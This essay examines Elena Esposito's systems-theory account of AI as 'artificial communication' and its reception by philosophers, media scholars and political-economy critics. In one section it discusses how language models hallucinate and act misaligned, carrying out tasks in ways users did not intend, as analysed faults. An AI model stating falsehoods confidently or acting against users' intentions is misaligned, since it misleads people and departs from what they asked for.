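# Elena Esposito's systems-theory account of AI: its influence and its critics

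## What Esposito argues about algorithms

Elena Esposito is an Italian sociologist who teaches at Bielefeld University in Germany and at the University of Bologna. She studied philosophy under Umberto Eco and wrote her doctorate at Bielefeld under Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998). In Luhmann's social systems theory, society consists of communications, not people or their thoughts. Esposito has worked on fashion, finance and social memory, and for more than a decade she has applied Luhmann's theory to algorithms. She uses the term "artificial communication" for communication in which one partner is an algorithm that does not understand the content.

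In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Esposito (2025) asks what happens to communication when one of the partners is a machine. She prefers this to the usual question of how intelligent chatbots and search engines are, because researchers have no shared definition of intelligence but know a good deal about communication and how its forms have changed. She makes three main claims: communication doesn't require the machine to understand, sociologists can describe society without judging it, and people can control opaque machines without understanding them. Her account rests on the first claim, most of which comes from Luhmann.

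Esposito set out the argument in *Artificial Communication?* (2017), an article in the German sociology journal *Zeitschrift für Soziologie*. The article grew out of her inaugural lecture as holder of the 2015 Niklas Luhmann Guest Professorship at Bielefeld. A heavily revised version became the first chapter of her book *Artificial Communication* (MIT Press, 2022). Some of the revisions change the meaning of a central term.

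### Luhmann's model of communication

Most theories describe communication as a transfer. A sender puts a thought into words, and the communication succeeds if at least part of that thought reaches the receiver. If this is right, nobody can communicate with a machine that has no thoughts.

Luhmann replaced the idea of communication as transfer with a definition of it as the unity of three selections, each of which could have turned out otherwise. *Information* is the selection of one piece of news from all the possible ones. *Utterance* (in German, *Mitteilung*) is the act of conveying it, which the speaker might have performed differently or not at all. *Understanding* occurs when a receiver grasps the information as something that someone conveyed. A woman who sees rain through her window gets information without communication. If her neighbour tells her that it is raining, she learns the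 same fact, but also that the neighbour chose to mention it, and she can wonder why.

For Esposito, communication occurs when a receiver understands something as an utterance, whatever the sender had in mind. An author whose book nobody reads has therefore not communicated. Esposito also gives two examples of communication that occurs by mistake. Someone waves a hand to chase away a fly, and an onlooker takes the gesture for a goodbye. A reader finds a shopping list by the poet Eugenio Montale and interprets it as a poem. Both mistakes have consequences, since the onlooker may approach the person who waved and the reader may publish an article on the poem.

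The receiver's private thoughts do not settle what the communication means either. In a note to the book, Esposito specifies that "understanding" here refers to the meanings available to any possible participant, not to what one receiver thinks.

Luhmann thus separated communication from consciousness, but he thought communication still required it, because someone has to pay attention and only conscious beings do that. Their thoughts, however, are not part of the communication. In Esposito's example, layers of rock enter communication only when a geologist writes about them and somebody reads the article. The readers then communicate with the geologist, not with the rock, and they do so without access to the geologist's thoughts.

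The last element is double contingency, a term from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. An action is contingent if it could have been different. Contingency is double when each of two partners could act otherwise, knows that the other could too, and considers what the other may do when deciding how to act. Esposito treats double contingency as the defining condition of communication, so it is also the test that a machine has to pass. A watch is informative, but it fails this test because its owner does not ask what it intends or get angry with it for being late. If it became unpredictable, the owner would think it broken rather than original, as the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster remarked of traditional machines in general.

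### Machines that do not understand

If the sender's thoughts are not part of communication, then a sender without thoughts is at least conceivable. Esposito adds a point about the history of AI. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s tried to reproduce human reasoning. She argues that their successors built machines that worked because they stopped trying to do this. She borrows the philosopher Hans Blumenberg's comparison with flight, which people achieved once they stopped building machines that flapped their wings.

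Esposito's standard example is machine translation. In her account, the programs began to work well when programmers stopped teaching them grammar and rules. The programs now search for regularities in enormous quantities of multilingual text, and they translate from Chinese although neither they nor their programmers know the language. Similarly, recommendation systems suggest films based on what other people chose, with no knowledge of the films.

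These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one Esposito draws. Programmers did stop writing human rules into their software, and performance rose. But a system might acquire something that deserves to be called understanding through training, even if nobody set out to build it in. Esposito offers no test that would exclude this, and her evidence consists of how engineers describe their aims and methods. Her theory does not need such a test, however, because if the receiver completes the communication, it occurs whether or not the machine understands.

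The theory requires contingency, but an algorithm follows its instructions and does not choose. Its designers still want answers that users could not have predicted but that fit their requests, an aim Esposito describes as a "controlled lack of control". She argues that this unpredictability has to come from people, which raises the question of which people supply it.

### Luhmann's card index

Luhmann built up a card index, or *Zettelkasten*, over several decades. He introduced his essay *Kommunikation mit Zettelkästen* (1981) as empirical social research about "myself and another: my card index". The equipment was ordinary. An English translation, *Communications with Zettelkastens*, lists wooden boxes with drawers and small paper slips written on the front only. The index was unusual for its dense network of references between the slips. Schmidt calls it a surprise generator in *Der Zettelkasten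 Niklas Luhmanns als Überraschungsgenerator*.

Luhmann came to the box with a query and followed the references from slip to slip until he reached a combination of ideas that he had never written down. In terms of the three selections, that combination was the information, which was new to him even though he had written every slip. He attributed it to the box and not to his earlier self, who had never put those ideas together, and this attribution takes the place of an utterance. He understood the result as an answer to his query and went on working with it. The network of references is essential because Esposito does not count merely looking up a forgotten note as communication.

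Double contingency fits less well because the box decided nothing. Luhmann found it unpredictable and responsive, but he himself had put in whatever was unpredictable. In 2017, Esposito first writes that communication has occurred, but a few paragraphs later she refers to Luhmann's "alleged communication" with the box and to a "surrogate" of double contingency. She concludes that the user communicates with the machine, but not the other way around. She says the same of the robotic toys that MIT researcher Sherry Turkle observed in use. Children and elderly people project their own contingency onto the toys.

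Esposito introduced the term "virtual contingency" for cases like these. In the 2017 article, it means that users face their own contingency, reworked and reflected so that it simulates the conditions of communication. She compares this to a mirror, in which people can see themselves from a new angle without meeting anyone else. For algorithms that reflect other people's choices, she used the term "virtual double contingency".

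In the book's first chapter, Esposito leaves out the card index and redefines virtual contingency as the ability of algorithms to use the contingency of users to act as competent communication partners. Users now get back the perspective of other users. Virtual contingency in this later sense is the unpredictability that an algorithm shows its users and derives from other users' choices. Readers who apply this definition to the article will misread its passages on toys and card indexes.

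### PageRank and the choices of other people

Google began ranking web pages in 1998 with an algorithm called PageRank. Competitors such as Yahoo relied on experts to organise the web, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, used the links people had already placed on their own pages. A page ranks highly if many pages link to it, or if a few highly ranked pages do.

This definition is circular, but the circle has a solution. In the simplest version, each page divides its rank equally among the pages to which it links:

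R(u) = Σ R(v) / N(v)

Here R(u) is the rank of page u, the sum runs over all pages v that link to u, and N(v) is the number of links on page v. Suppose that page A links to B and C, page B links to C, and page C links to A. If the ranks add up to 1, the only solution is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. Page A has a single incoming link and still ties with C, because that link comes from C and carries all of C's rank. The calculation uses nothing on the three pages except the links.

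A person who types a query into Google receives an ordered list of results. This list is the information, and it did not exist in that form before the query. The utterance is harder to identify, because the people who made the links were not addressing the searcher and could not know how Google would use them, and the algorithm meant nothing by the list. Esposito concludes that users can attribute the information only to the algorithm itself. Understanding lies with the searcher, who reads the list as an answer and clicks on a result. Google can use the click to adjust later rankings.

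Luhmann's card index surprised him by rearranging his own past choices. PageRank goes further because it surprises searchers with the choices of strangers, any of whom could have linked to something else.

PageRank is a better example of indifference to content than Google search as a whole. By Esposito's own account, the company later added more than two hundred other signals, including the terms that appear on a page. Her treatment of the utterance also remains a weak point. In the 2017 article, she concedes that understanding in these cases is no longer oriented to the meaning of an utterance, and she calls this the real innovation. Someone who thinks communication requires such an orientation could accept her whole description and still conclude that searchers do not communicate with Google.

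Esposito allowed for that conclusion at the end of the article, where she left open whether theorists should widen the concept of communication or decide that algorithms are not partners. She repeated the choice in the book. She was more definite later, when she wrote of ChatGPT and similar systems that "one communicates with the algorithm". She argued that people contribute to such systems in at least three phases: they produce the training data, tune the system's behaviour, and give the feedback that directs it. This is recognisably the explanation she gave for PageRank, with a much larger range of human material in place of links.

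Game-playing programs are harder to explain with Esposito's claim that algorithms' unpredictability derives from users' behaviour. Google's AlphaGo learned Go from amateurs' online games and then from millions of games against itself. In March 2016 it defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in one game astonished observers. Esposito interprets this as human contingency that an algorithm had processed in an unprecedented way, and insists that no algorithm can generate contingency independently. Yet she says in a note that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Its programmers still supplied the rules and the criterion for winning, but the surprise in its moves cannot have come from the choices of other players. Her claim works well for search engines and recommendation systems, but it is too strong as a statement about all learning machines.

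### The Balzan Prize

On 7 September 2026, the International Balzan Foundation announced that Esposito had won its prize for The Social Science of Digital Technology, one of four subjects it selected that year (*The 2026 Balzan Prizewinners*, 2026). The prize is worth 750,000 Swiss francs, half of which the winner must allocate to research projects by young scholars. The Italian president, Sergio Mattarella, presented it at the Quirinale Palace in Rome on 19 November, Il Giornale del Lazio reported in *Quirinale, il Presidente Mattarella consegna i Premi Balzan 2026* (2026).

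In a short citation on its page *Elena Esposito*, the Balzan Foundation honoured her theoretical contribution, above all the concept of artificial communication, and her empirical research on algorithmic prediction in finance, medicine and public policy. It credited her with "showing that algorithms can participate in social exchange in the absence of understanding", a firmer conclusion than she had reached in the article or the book. The foundation was more cautious about her influence, writing that her framework "could transform" the way social scientists engage with artificial intelligence. It gave no figures on how many researchers have adopted the framework.

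## Communication without understanding: who uses the idea and who disputes it

Researchers in computer science, philosophy and media studies have borrowed Esposito's claim that a machine need not understand anything for communication to occur. Most agree that an algorithm without a mind can contribute to communication. They disagree about whether this makes the algorithm a communication partner, and some critics deny that any communication takes place.

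### Explanations as communication

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make automated decisions understandable. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, a second program, the explainer, might show the applicant that a higher income would have led to approval. Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation. They commonly evaluate explanations by testing whether individual users understand them.

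In *Mind the Gap!* (2023), Keenan, a legal scholar, and Sokol, a computer scientist, argue that such tests leave out the social setting. They map Luhmann's three selections onto the explainer. Information is what the explainer picks out of the model's operations. The explainer has to leave most of them out, because the applicant could learn nothing from a full record of the calculation. Utterance is the form in which the selection appears, such as a sentence, a chart or a table. Understanding depends on the recipient and on the institution where the recipient works. A doctor reads a prediction about a patient according to medical protocols, and a court reviewing the same prediction would need a different explanation.

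Keenan and Sokol conclude from this that designers should offer more than one kind of explanation, let people ask follow-up questions, and keep the answers available for some time after the decision. They say designers should also find out how an organisation made such decisions before automating them.

Much of this advice doesn't depend on Luhmann's theory. Keenan and Sokol credit earlier social science with the finding that people want explanations to take the form of a dialogue. They also cite a 2020 framework, co-written by Esposito, that treats explaining as a two-way social process. Luhmann's theory adds a shift in focus from the individual to the organisation. For example, a study that tests doctors one at a time can show that they understood a chart, but not that their hospital can act on it.

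Keenan and Sokol disagree with Esposito on the central question, although they don't present it that way. They write that a machine explainer can only simulate communication, because it understands nothing and cannot change its mind. Yet they also endorse her view that the task is to design for artificial communication, which is hard to combine with the first claim. In Esposito's account the receiver completes the communication, so the machine's explanations can count as communication even though it understands nothing. Its lack of understanding does become a problem when the user asks a question, because the machine is then the receiver. Her account therefore covers only one direction of the dialogue that Keenan and Sokol recommend.

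### What philosophers and systems theorists do with it

Giustiniano (2022), in *Dalla cognizione alla comunicazione* ("From cognition to communication"), uses Esposito's account to ask what kind of knowledge algorithms produce. An algorithm is a finite series of unambiguous steps, so its results ought to be predictable, yet people consult machine-learning systems to find out things that nobody knew. Giustiniano explains this through the history of the field. The researchers who named AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 wanted to reproduce human reasoning. Later engineers returned to older ideas from cybernetics, including neural networks, and applied them to the traces that people leave online. These systems change their internal structure using data about how people use them.

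Giustiniano concludes that a society can learn about itself from patterns that no one had thought of. He also repeats Esposito's argument against trying to build a conscious machine. Nobody has direct access to another person's consciousness, so engineers would be trying to build something they cannot know, and they might not recognise it if they succeeded. This is a reason for engineers to choose another goal, but it does not show that their machines lack consciousness or understanding.

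Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, apply Luhmann more strictly. For Luhmann, a system that makes sense of things must distinguish itself from its environment and use that distinction in its operations. Zönnchen and his co-authors doubt that language models do this or ever will, though they do not rule it out. A model can produce a sentence about its own limits, but in their view it does so only because the sentence is a plausible continuation of the text.

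They do see a difference between language models and ordinary software. A conventional program does what its developers specified in a formal language. A neural network also absorbs traces of choices that people made in the texts it learned from and could have made differently. This is close to Esposito's concept of virtual contingency, and they adopt her term. They summarise the division of labour by saying that minds think, society communicates and language models compute.

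In Luhmann's vocabulary, that summary is compatible with their earlier statement that exchanges with language models are a form of communication, although the two seem to conflict. Luhmann held that only society communicates and that people merely contribute to communication. A model that only computes could contribute in its own way. But "partner" then becomes a rather weak word, since it refers to a position in an exchange and implies little about who or what occupies it. In a separate essay, Zönnchen places generative AI systems on a spectrum from tool to communication partner. He credits this idea to Esposito's book, though her own question about partners is yes-or-no and doesn't allow for degrees.

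Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also counts Morton among those who extend the theory, because Morton explicitly analyses language models as artificial communication partners. Fenoglio objects that neither Morton nor Keenan and Sokol discuss what makes a machine's output correct or who is accountable for it.

### Media research and a book review

Media researchers often discuss chatbots under the heading "communicative AI". When ZeMKI, the media research centre at the University of Bremen, announced a working paper on the subject, it pointed out that most existing theories presuppose two "morally autonomous selves", as the communication historian John Durham Peters put it. A chatbot does not really qualify as one. Luhmann's theory avoids this problem because it does not define communication by the selves who take part.

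The communication scholar Carlos Vidales complains that his field has shown little interest in what AI implies for communication theory. He finds no concern with this question in a survey that lists journalism and advertising among the main topics of research on AI. Vidales uses Esposito's proposal as his example of a theoretical response, but he doubts that communication is best described as the social production of meaning. He prefers cybersemiotics, a theory that treats communication together with information, meaning and cognition, and so brings back cognition, which Esposito deliberately set aside.

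D'Ambrosio (2023) reviewed Esposito's book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in *Intelligent or Communicative?* and accepted almost all of it. He is a philosopher who translates Chinese texts, and he reports that translation software was useless to him a few years earlier but now gives him drafts worth editing. He accepts Esposito's explanation that the programs improved once developers stopped trying to make them understand. His experience confirms that the programs improved but isn't evidence of why. He also agrees with her that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, measures communication rather than intelligence.

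D'Ambrosio then extends her argument to ethics. Programmers may be able to write rules for allocating ventilators, but everyday moral questions, such as how to deal with a difficult boss, require attention to the particular situation. He compares demanding a perfectly ethical AI to demanding that planes flap their wings. He does not object to the theory itself, but he closes by describing AI as a tool that people can use well or badly, which is the description Esposito wants to replace.

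### Is it an illusion?

Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario (2025), in *The bewitching AI*, hold that people who talk with a language model are under an illusion of communication. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, they treat understanding as something public that people show in what they do together, and they do not argue that the model lacks an inner life. This makes their argument harder for Esposito to dismiss, since she too refuses to consider what goes on inside the participants.

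Their argument depends on a distinction between regularity and constancy. A speaker shows regularity by using words in the usual patterns. Constancy means keeping to the same points of reference throughout a conversation, which requires agreement about definitions and about particular judgments. For instance, if two people have settled which of two bridges is closed, the rest of their conversation has to be consistent with that. Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario say language models have regularity without constancy, because the models cannot keep track of negations and contradictions in a dialogue. Users miss this because they follow familiar routines blindly and assume understanding until something proves them wrong.

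Part of the disagreement is about the word "communication". Esposito could grant that chatbot users are mistaken about the machine, like the onlooker who thought someone waving away a fly was waving goodbye, and still keep her conclusion. Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario require more than a single successful reply. They ask whether the parties can keep talking about the same thing, which is not settled by the fact that the receiver completes the communication.

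The factual premise is outdated. Current models can follow negations and contradictions through long proofs and programming tasks, which they could not do if they had no constancy at all. Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario expected models to improve but argued that this would only deepen the illusion, because models would get better at the stereotyped parts of conversation. But if understanding is public and shows itself in practice, good enough practice must at some point count as evidence of understanding. Their position needs a test that goes beyond stereotyped exchanges and that a model could in principle pass.

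*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument based on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It holds that chatbots are not proper communicative agents in his sense because, although they adjust to what users type, they do not reflect on norms and change course as a result. Esposito could accept this without changing her account, since she does not claim that algorithms reflect on norms.

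### Telling humans and algorithms apart

Someone who calls a theory too abstract may mean that its concepts are too general to tell cases apart, that it yields no testable predictions, or only that it is hard to read. The last complaint is the least serious, and D'Ambrosio explained the main ideas to a general audience in a short review.

In *Glory and Misery of Communication Theory at the Age of Artificial Sociality*, an essay on Esposito's book, Rezaev and Tregubova (2024) call her use of Luhmann the most successful attempt within communication studies to analyse how people and algorithms interact. But they also say her concepts make it difficult to grasp how the two differ. The two sociologists had written earlier about the difference between communication and *obshchenie*, a Russian word they translate as "social intercourse", and they look to other concepts from sociology and psychology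 for what Luhmann's leave out.

Esposito's fullest recent statement, *Answer engines and other communication partners* (*Communication Theory*, 2026), bears on this complaint, although it cites none of these critics. In it, she places chatbots in a history of media. In conversation, people can learn only what someone present knows. Writing put them in touch with absent authors, and printing multiplied the available texts until readers needed catalogues, which search engines later automated.

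The article changes Esposito's position on Google, whose PageRank had been her leading example of an algorithm as a communication partner. She now treats the search engine as a medium that connects the searcher with the people who wrote the pages: "One communicates through Google Search, not with Google Search." A chatbot is different because it composes an answer that, in many cases, no human had formulated before. She presents this as a difference between technologies and does not revisit her earlier analysis of PageRank.

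The revision makes the theory more precise. It also removes the problem of finding an utterance in a ranked list, since the utterances are now on the pages the list links to. But it removes an example that many readers relied on, including D'Ambrosio, who cited PageRank as evidence of communicative competence.

Esposito uses the same media history to sort AI systems by the kind of communication they offer:

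| System | Human counterpart | Main limitation or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Consulting a catalogue to reach other authors | Users must choose among sources, but can see who said what |
| Basic chatbot | Conversation with someone present | Answers suit the user, but come only from the training data |
| Chatbot that retrieves documents | Conversation with an expert who looks things up | Answers suit the user and can lead back to the sources |
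| Specialised system | Choosing a doctor or a lawyer | Users expect particular skills and judge the answers accordingly |

Esposito argues that people still use search engines when it matters who said something and in what words, as with scientific or personal texts. The categories separate different cases, though the boundary between the two kinds of chatbot has blurred. She acknowledges in a note that several chatbots already have retrieval built in, but defends the distinction as a conceptual one.

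Esposito is less successful at separating machines from people. She writes that the artificial partner is not an alter ego. It only simulates empathy, knows the world only through its data, and cannot perceive anything for itself. These distinctions are reasonable, but they concern what a machine can feel, know and perceive. Esposito set such questions aside when she moved from intelligence to communication, and she has to bring them back to explain what is artificial about artificial communication. Only virtual contingency distinguishes machines from people in the theory's own terms, because it traces the machine's unpredictability to other people's choices. Rezaev and Tregubova therefore still have a point after the 2026 article.

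### Predictions and empirical research

The 2026 article offers some material for judging whether the theory yields testable predictions, because Esposito uses the theory to explain two familiar faults of language models. One is hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false or invented. The other is misalignment, in which it carries out a task in a way the user did not intend or would not approve.

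Esposito argues that hallucinations are impossible to eliminate because the system has to answer every request, even when its data are inadequate, and cannot check its answers against the world outside those data. Both reasons apply to particular designs more than to communication as such, since developers can train a model to decline a question or let it consult other sources. Esposito also reports that hallucinations became rarer as models grew more powerful, then more frequent in the reasoning models of 2025. She attributes the rise to models becoming closed to outside contributions when they reflect on their own output. But she offers this explanation after the fact, and her prediction that some errors will remain is compatible with almost any trend, including a continued decline.

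Esposito explains misalignment by pointing to the people who guide a model through training data, fine-tuning and prompts. Nobody can fully coordinate them in advance, so their influences may conflict. Her example is a Google chatbot that produced images of dark-skinned Nazi officials because its developers had tuned it to show racial variety, which overrode the historical data. An investigator could use this account to look for the conflict behind a given failure.

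Esposito also tries to explain why systems that retrieve documents hallucinate less. She attributes this to the users, who apply their own judgment about where to look when they choose a database such as PubMed or Reddit. A simpler explanation is that the model now has the relevant documents in its input. Researchers could test her claim directly by comparing the answers when users choose the database with the answers when a program chooses it. If the users' choice made no difference, her explanation would be wrong, but this would not refute her definition of communication.

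In an interview with Papini, *Why we trust calculators more than AI*, Esposito suggested that people distrust AI more than calculators partly because they compare it with human intelligence, and that talking about artificial communication could reduce their discomfort. She offered this as a hypothesis and cited no experiment. Psychologists could test it by describing the same system to different people in different terms.

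Her own empirical research covers prediction, explainability and generative AI. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), the European Research Council awarded her a grant of about 2.1 million euros to study algorithmic forecasts in insurance, medicine and policing. In one study in this area, she and five co-authors asked whether telematics, which records how people drive, can improve their driving. In another, she and two colleagues used computational analysis to examine how algorithmic prediction affects the relationship between the epidemiology of populations and the epidemiology of individual patients. She co-leads a project at the universities of Bielefeld and Paderborn on explaining machine-learning models through dialogue. Since 2023 she has led research on the acceptance and use of generative AI as part of a large Italian programme.

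Most of these questions can be answered without Luhmann's theory. A researcher with any theory of communication could use an insurer's records to check whether drivers improved. Luhmann's theory may have led researchers to the questions, for example by drawing attention to how people respond to predictions about themselves, but that would not make the results evidence for it.

A 2024 study by Esposito and Ole Pütz, *Performance without understanding: How ChatGPT relies on humans to repair conversational trouble*, comes closer to the theory. It found that ChatGPT relies on people for "repair", the term conversation researchers use for sorting out misunderstandings. Esposito would expect this, as would Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario, since both sides deny that language models understand. The result therefore supports a premise they share, but it cannot settle whether such exchanges are communication.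 A model that noticed and repaired misunderstandings without help would cast doubt on that premise but not on Esposito's definition of communication, which requires nothing of the machine.

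## Description without moral judgement: the objection about power and ownership

Luhmann's definition of society also excludes human beings. In *Systems Theory and Algorithmic Futures* (2021), an interview with the political scientist Katrin Sold and the sociologist Bénédicte Zimmermann, Esposito said, "Society then is communication, while human beings stand outside of it." Luhmann called what lies outside a system its environment, and he thought it important because no system can exist without one. But sociologists who follow him describe communications without judging whether they are good or bad for people.

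Political economists, who study who owns a technology, who profits from it and what power this gives them, could object to this. In Esposito's theory, everyone whose contributions shape a chatbot is a source of contingency. The theory does not distinguish between a worker who labels data for a low wage, a reader who clicks on a link out of curiosity and someone whose records a company bought to build a profile. It also leaves out the company that owns the model and keeps the revenue.

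The omission could also make the theory wrong, not just incomplete. An algorithm reflects its users' choices only after its owner has decided which choices to collect and what the system should maximise. If a company adjusts a search ranking to sell more advertising, users see results shaped by the company's interests and mistake them for the combined judgement of strangers. Virtual contingency would then come partly from the owner, whom Esposito's definition does not mention.

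The objection is too strong where it concerns companies. Luhmann counted organisations, including companies, as social systems, so a company that owns a model belongs to society and is outside only the exchange between the user and the model. The objection has more force for data workers and profiled people, because Luhmann placed human beings outside society, although others can communicate with them and about them.

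### Who has made the objection

No published critic appears to have raised this objection against Esposito by name. Rezaev and Tregubova, for example, criticise her on other grounds. José Luis González Callejas, a social scientist at the Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana in Mexico, comes close in his review of Esposito's book, where he writes that algorithms owe their efficiency to a "parasitic exploitation" of what users do online. But he uses the phrase to explain how the algorithms work and doesn't ask who profits.

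The sociologist Sascha Dickel (2022), in *Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen* ("The cybernetic view and its limits"), discusses Esposito together with other systems theorists of digital society. He argues that they treat people and computers alike as processors of information. This approach works well for a world that is already digital, but it hides how things became digital. Dickel wants sociologists to study interfaces, the points at which something becomes data and the remainder is lost. A device that monitors driving, for example, may record that the driver braked hard but not that a child ran into the road. Researchers could also ask who designed the device and for whose benefit, though Dickel's own criticism is about translation into data rather than ownership.

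In the older dispute over norms, Habermas complained that Luhmann's theory of how social systems maintain themselves provides no standard for judging whether they should be maintained. Kjaer argues in *Systems in Context* that the debate lasted until Luhmann's death in 1998 and that the two men's positions converged. Kjaer suggests that in legal theory one can read Habermas's work as a normative superstructure on top of Luhmann's description of society. If so, Esposito could describe algorithms and leave others to judge them.

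Scott Lash, whose work Dickel summarises, worries about power more directly. He holds that power now operates less by setting norms than by creating facts, and he considers Luhmann the leading theorist of this new order. Nosthoff (2026), in *Kybernetik und Kritik*, connects today's digital capitalism with cybernetics, the science of communication and control on which Luhmann drew. Lash and Nosthoff are both criticising something much broader than Esposito's account. Nosthoff also thinks some well-known studies of platform and surveillance capitalism tend to reduce technology to an effect of economics. A study of who owns Google would not explain why people take a ranked list as an answer.

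### A Marxist supplement

Wilrich Jeffrey Nieto's *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* brings ownership and labour into Esposito's account. The article, published in a journal hosted by the University of Cologne, combines her concept of artificial communication with Karl Marx's theory of alienation.

Nieto starts from Marx's idea that people realise their abilities in the things they make and come to know those abilities by seeing them in the results. Marx called the world that people transform in this way humanised nature. Nieto includes language models in it because they rework traces of how people have used language. A chatbot's user therefore has a hidden relationship with the anonymous people who wrote the training texts. So far this is close to Esposito's account, which also traces the machine's abilities to the people whose data it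 uses.

Marx's theory, unlike Esposito's, holds that when someone else controls people's work and owns its product, the product confronts them as an alien power. Nieto argues that this has happened with language models. The companies that sell them depend on unpaid contributors, content moderators, annotators, engineers and hardware workers, and race, gender and geography affect who does which job. Because alienation results from these arrangements and not from making things as such, Nieto thinks people could end it by having developers, users, maintainers and cultural workers design and govern the systems together.

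Nieto presents this as a supplement to Esposito's account rather than an objection, writing that Marx's idea "complements" her concept. Nieto also applies the proposal to a problem Esposito raised: how to control machines that work without understanding. Nieto would leave the machines opaque and put them under democratic control.

The two accounts fit together less easily than Nieto suggests. Esposito regards bias as inseparable from a machine's performance, because algorithms learn from users and users are biased. If she is right, a model that a cooperative trained on the same texts would have much of the same bias. Common ownership could change who profits and who decides what to do about the bias, but it would not remove the cause. Nieto also gives no evidence about particular workers' wages or contracts, so the article shows where labour would enter the theory but not how badly the industry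 treats its workers.

### Criticism without knowing better

Esposito has defended her refusal to judge, although not against the objection about ownership. The journal *Constructivist Foundations* published the interview with Sold and Zimmermann, as well as comments on it by other scholars and her reply to them.

In the interview, Esposito denied that the Frankfurt School has a monopoly on criticism. The Frankfurt School is a tradition of social theory that began in the 1920s and criticises capitalist society in the hope of changing it. She said that its members often implicitly claim to be right and avoid criticising their own position. Systems theorists cannot do this, because they assume that every point of view has a blind spot. She suggested that systems theory could in this sense be "an even more critical version" of the Frankfurt School's critical theory. She later described the remark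 as somewhat ironic.

Esposito also explained that she uses the word "paradox" differently from critics of capitalism, who speak of its paradoxes to mean that something has gone wrong. She means a difficulty that arises whenever observers try to include themselves in what they observe, and that they can only face or work around.

According to Esposito, Edmundo Balsemão Pires, a philosopher at the University of Coimbra, commented that description and moral judgement are deeply connected in the critical tradition, and he doubted that criticism could avoid the moral grounds of the Enlightenment. The communication researchers Wiebke Loosen and Armin Scholl raised a more practical concern, distinguishing an algorithm's reliability, or whether it does what its designers programmed it to do, from the validity or desirability of the result.

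In *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes* (2021), Esposito begins her answer to Balsemão Pires by agreeing that rejecting criticism is itself criticism, so she cannot simply abandon it. She then turns to second-order observation, observing how other people observe, including what their point of view keeps them from seeing. Critics who reveal someone else's blind spot have one too. They can discover it by changing their point of view, but the new one will have its own blind spot.

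Esposito argues that sociology belongs to the society it observes, so sociologists have no outside position from which to announce what is right. In her view, the Frankfurt School overlooks this when its members speak as if they stood outside society. She concludes that systems theory "cannot adopt a normative attitude" or tell people what to do, but can still criticise without "knowing better". Following Luhmann, she recommends looking at what everyone considers normal and explaining why it was improbable.

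Esposito is right that critics are part of society and can be wrong about it. This should make them modest, but it doesn't give them a reason to stop making moral judgements. Someone can call a wage unfair while admitting they may have overlooked something. Esposito acknowledges that descriptions have blind spots too, yet she continues to describe society. If blind spots don't rule out describing society, she needs a further argument to show that they rule out judging it, and she doesn't give one.

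Her picture of the Frankfurt School is also too simple. Max Horkheimer, one of the school's founders, criticised other theorists in *Traditional and Critical Theory* (1937) for ignoring their own place in society. He concluded that theorists should take sides knowingly, whereas Esposito begins from much the same observation and concludes that they should not take sides.

### Accurate predictions and worse prevention

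Esposito answers Loosen and Scholl with an example from her research on predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime and decide where or on whom to concentrate. She distinguishes predictive effectiveness, which is whether the forecasts come true, from preventive effectiveness, which is whether acting on them reduces crime. She notes that the accuracy of such forecasts is highly doubtful but assumes for the sake of argument that they are correct.

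The argument, which comes from the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007), depends on how strongly people respond to policing. If the people the software identifies often have no real choice, extra surveillance will not deter many of them from crime. Other people might respond more strongly, but the police now pay less attention to them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the profiled group commits 100 crimes a year and everyone else commits 60. The police then move patrols towards the profiled group. Its crimes fall to 98, while everyone else's rise to 66. The forecast that the profiled group would commit more crimes was correct, but the total has risen from 160 to 164.

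More generally, suppose a patrol prevents *a* crimes when it watches the profiled group and would prevent *b* crimes among everyone else. Moving the patrol to the profiled group changes total crime by *b* − *a*, so crime rises whenever *b* is larger than *a*. This is true however accurate the forecast is, because it predicts how many crimes each group commits, not how each group responds to the police.

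This is a good argument against judging police software by its accuracy alone. Whether crime rises in a real city depends on *a* and *b*, and Esposito doesn't measure either. The argument applies most directly to software that profiles people, but predictive policing in Germany has forecast places rather than individuals, according to an abstract by her colleague Simon Egbert on the project's page at Universität Bielefeld. It could apply to neighbourhoods too, but researchers would have to measure how crime in each one responds to patrols.

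People also adapt the software's output before patrols act on it. Egbert and Maximilian Heimstädt followed the designers of a German police forecasting system for twelve months and found that the designers adjusted the number of predictions, and the times and areas these covered, according to what they thought officers could act on. The result of a forecast therefore depends partly on the designers' judgement.

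Esposito answers only part of Loosen and Scholl's question. She shows that a correct forecast can have an undesirable result, but the result she has in mind is more crime, which almost everyone opposes. If *a* were larger than *b*, concentrating on the profiled group would reduce crime. Her argument would then give no reason to object, even though an innocent member of that group might think it unfair that the police kept stopping him.

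She also relies on norms in the example. She assumes that less crime is better, and adds that policing of this kind would not comply with von Foerster's "ethical imperative", the principle that people should act to increase the number of choices. Two paragraphs later she writes that systems theory cannot be normative. She could reply that the norms are von Foerster's or society's and that she only observes them. But then she would be describing a conflict between norms, which doesn't answer Loosen and Scholl's question about which results are desirable.

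### Ownership, labour and profit

None of this answers the objection about political economy. In her reply, Esposito mentions companies only in passing, as one possible reason why algorithms are obscure to outsiders. She does not discuss ownership, labour or profit, and nobody in the exchange seems to have asked her about them.

The book looks more promising, with one chapter on personalisation and profiling and another on algorithmic memory and the right to be forgotten, which allows people to ask for the removal of links to information about themselves. Nieto takes from these chapters the ideas that algorithms personalise their results without recognising anyone as an individual and that they work in an "eternal present" without human memory. Nieto also reports Esposito's view that bias and surveillance are signs that algorithms work, not that they have failed. A passage on ownership or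 labour would have been very useful for a Marxist article, but Nieto cites the book for neither and relies on Marx and later Marxist writers instead.

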